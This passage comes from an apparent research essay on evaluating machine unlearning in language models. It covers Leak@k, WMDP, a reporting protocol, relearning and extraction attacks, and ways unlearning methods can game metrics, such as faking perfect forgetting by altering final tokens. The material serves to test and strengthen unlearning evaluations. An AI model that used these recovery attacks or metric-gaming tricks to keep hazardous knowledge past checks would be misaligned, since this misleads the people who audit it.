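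WMDP has no reference, and its multiple-choice questions make guessing even easier. A model that picked one of four options at random would have a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries, so RMU's rising accuracy on WMDP as $k$ grows could be partly guesswork. Reisizadeh and colleagues also had a language model grade written answers, which are better evidence because there are no options to guess from. RMU's leakage rose with $k$ on this test too when sampling was highly random. NPO scored 0 on the same test because it wrote gibberish, so Leak@k also needs to be paired with a utility metric.

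Leak@k measures either knowledge or wording, depending on the score it uses for each answer. The only attack it tests is repeated questioning, so a model with a low Leak@k could still recover the facts after brief further training.

### A reporting protocol

The current version of Khan and colleagues' paper recommends a way of reporting results that doesn't depend on a single score. It starts with their checks on memorization and the scorer, and asks for the first to include reworded or reordered questions. Its other main rules are:

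- Remove duplicates shared by the forget and retain sets.
- Compare each unlearned model with the retrained reference and with the original model, which serves as a do-nothing baseline.
- Test several update strengths, and read forget accuracy relative to the reference's.
- Use statistical tests that allow for runs with shared seeds or settings not being independent.
- Publish the components and weights of any combined score, show how much the weights matter, and don't present the score as proof of erasure.

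The do-nothing baseline is probably the most useful baseline for the effort, since the original model already exists. It would show how little the Unified Quality Score rewards forgetting. Suppose a method cuts forget accuracy from 0.95 to 0.35 and lowers retain accuracy by 0.03. Together, these changes lower the score by about 0.01, so the original model would score higher unless another metric made up the difference.

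The protocol covers the first two demands well, through its checks on memorization and the scorer, but it does much less about attacks. Khan and colleagues' recovery test only reorders the answer options, and they say stronger probes might recover more. The rules that need a reference can't be applied to WMDP or RWKU, but researchers can still audit the scorer, include the original model, and test several update strengths on those benchmarks.

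*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) proposes WMDP++, an extension of the WMDP benchmark for hazardous knowledge. It adds active attempts to extract the unlearned information, as well as harmless questions close to the hazardous topics. For instance, a question about how vaccines work could show whether a method had removed too much biology. WMDP++ usefully complements Khan and colleagues' protocol, which has no equivalent of either test.

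### Should every comparison include attacks?

Dorna and colleagues describe attacks and other stress tests as essential for testing robustness, and usually critical when a model's owner has to verify compliance. But they reserve tests that change the model's weights for final audits, because of the computation and access required, and leave these tests out of their leaderboard rankings.

The compute that attacks require is a reason to leave them out of tuning, but a much weaker reason to leave them out of the final ranking. Eight methods with about 27 trials each produce roughly 200 models, and running six attacks on every one would take some 1,200 further runs. Attacking only the best model from each method would take 48. A single attack can also be quite short. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), for example, relearning means finetuning once on the whole forget set.

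Limited access is an obstacle for outsiders who test a company's model through its interface, but not for most published comparisons, which use models with public weights.

The opposing view is that scoring a model without attacking it reveals little about its hazardous knowledge. The best evidence is from Che and colleagues' attacks, where ordinary WMDP scores did not show which methods would resist tampering. Tests of internal activations also support this view. Cosma and Finke (2026) argue in *RULER* that a model can pass the usual output tests, including membership inference, while its activations still encode the records it was meant to forget.

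This argument is convincing for hazardous knowledge in models with public weights. It is less convincing when a novelist wants a company's chatbot to stop reciting a book, because repeated sampling and reworded questions are closer to what the chatbot's users could do.

### Tuning, ranking and optimising against a metric

If researchers choose the best of 27 models by a metric and then report the same score, the result will be too high. If all 27 are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, the highest score will be about two standard errors above the true value on average. Methods with more trials or noisier scores benefit more from this selection. Scoring the chosen model on new questions removes the advantage.

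Ranking methods on a completely different metric from the one used for tuning can also make the ranking depend on properties that the tuning ignored. Dorna and colleagues' main ranking, for example, depended partly on privacy, which they had left out of the tuning. A better compromise would be to measure the same properties in both stages by different means. Researchers could tune on answer probability, for instance, and rank on a judge's verdict about written replies to reworded questions. Privacy is harder to measure in two different ways without a retrained reference model.

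New questions don't help much once methods are designed to do well on a particular metric. RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues introduced along with Leak@k, is an early example. During training, it repeatedly samples the model's answers, uses a metric such as the entailment score to find the ones that leak, and adds them to the forget set. It gets by far the best Leak@k result when Leak@k is computed with the entailment score.

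Part of this may be real progress, since RULE blocks many wordings of an answer instead of one and has the best utility score in the comparison. But at $k = 128$ RULE scores 0.041 and the reference scores 0.622, so a model that had never learned the facts would guess the answers far more often. RULE is the furthest from the reference of the seven methods. If a model is asked for an author's genre 128 times and names every common genre except historical fiction, an observer might infer that historical fiction is the answer. This could expose a deleted record, though it hardly matters for hazardous knowledge.

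Extraction strength would be even easier to exploit. Because the score depends only on the last wrong token, a method could get a perfect forgetting score by teaching the model to change the last word of every answer, even if the model kept all the facts. Researchers already use extraction strength to guide model mixing, and a search for low values might find such models by accident.

A benchmark's organisers could reduce this risk by keeping some of the questions, judges and attacks secret until methods are submitted. Other researchers could not reproduce the ranking until the organisers released them, and the organisers would then need new ones for the next round.
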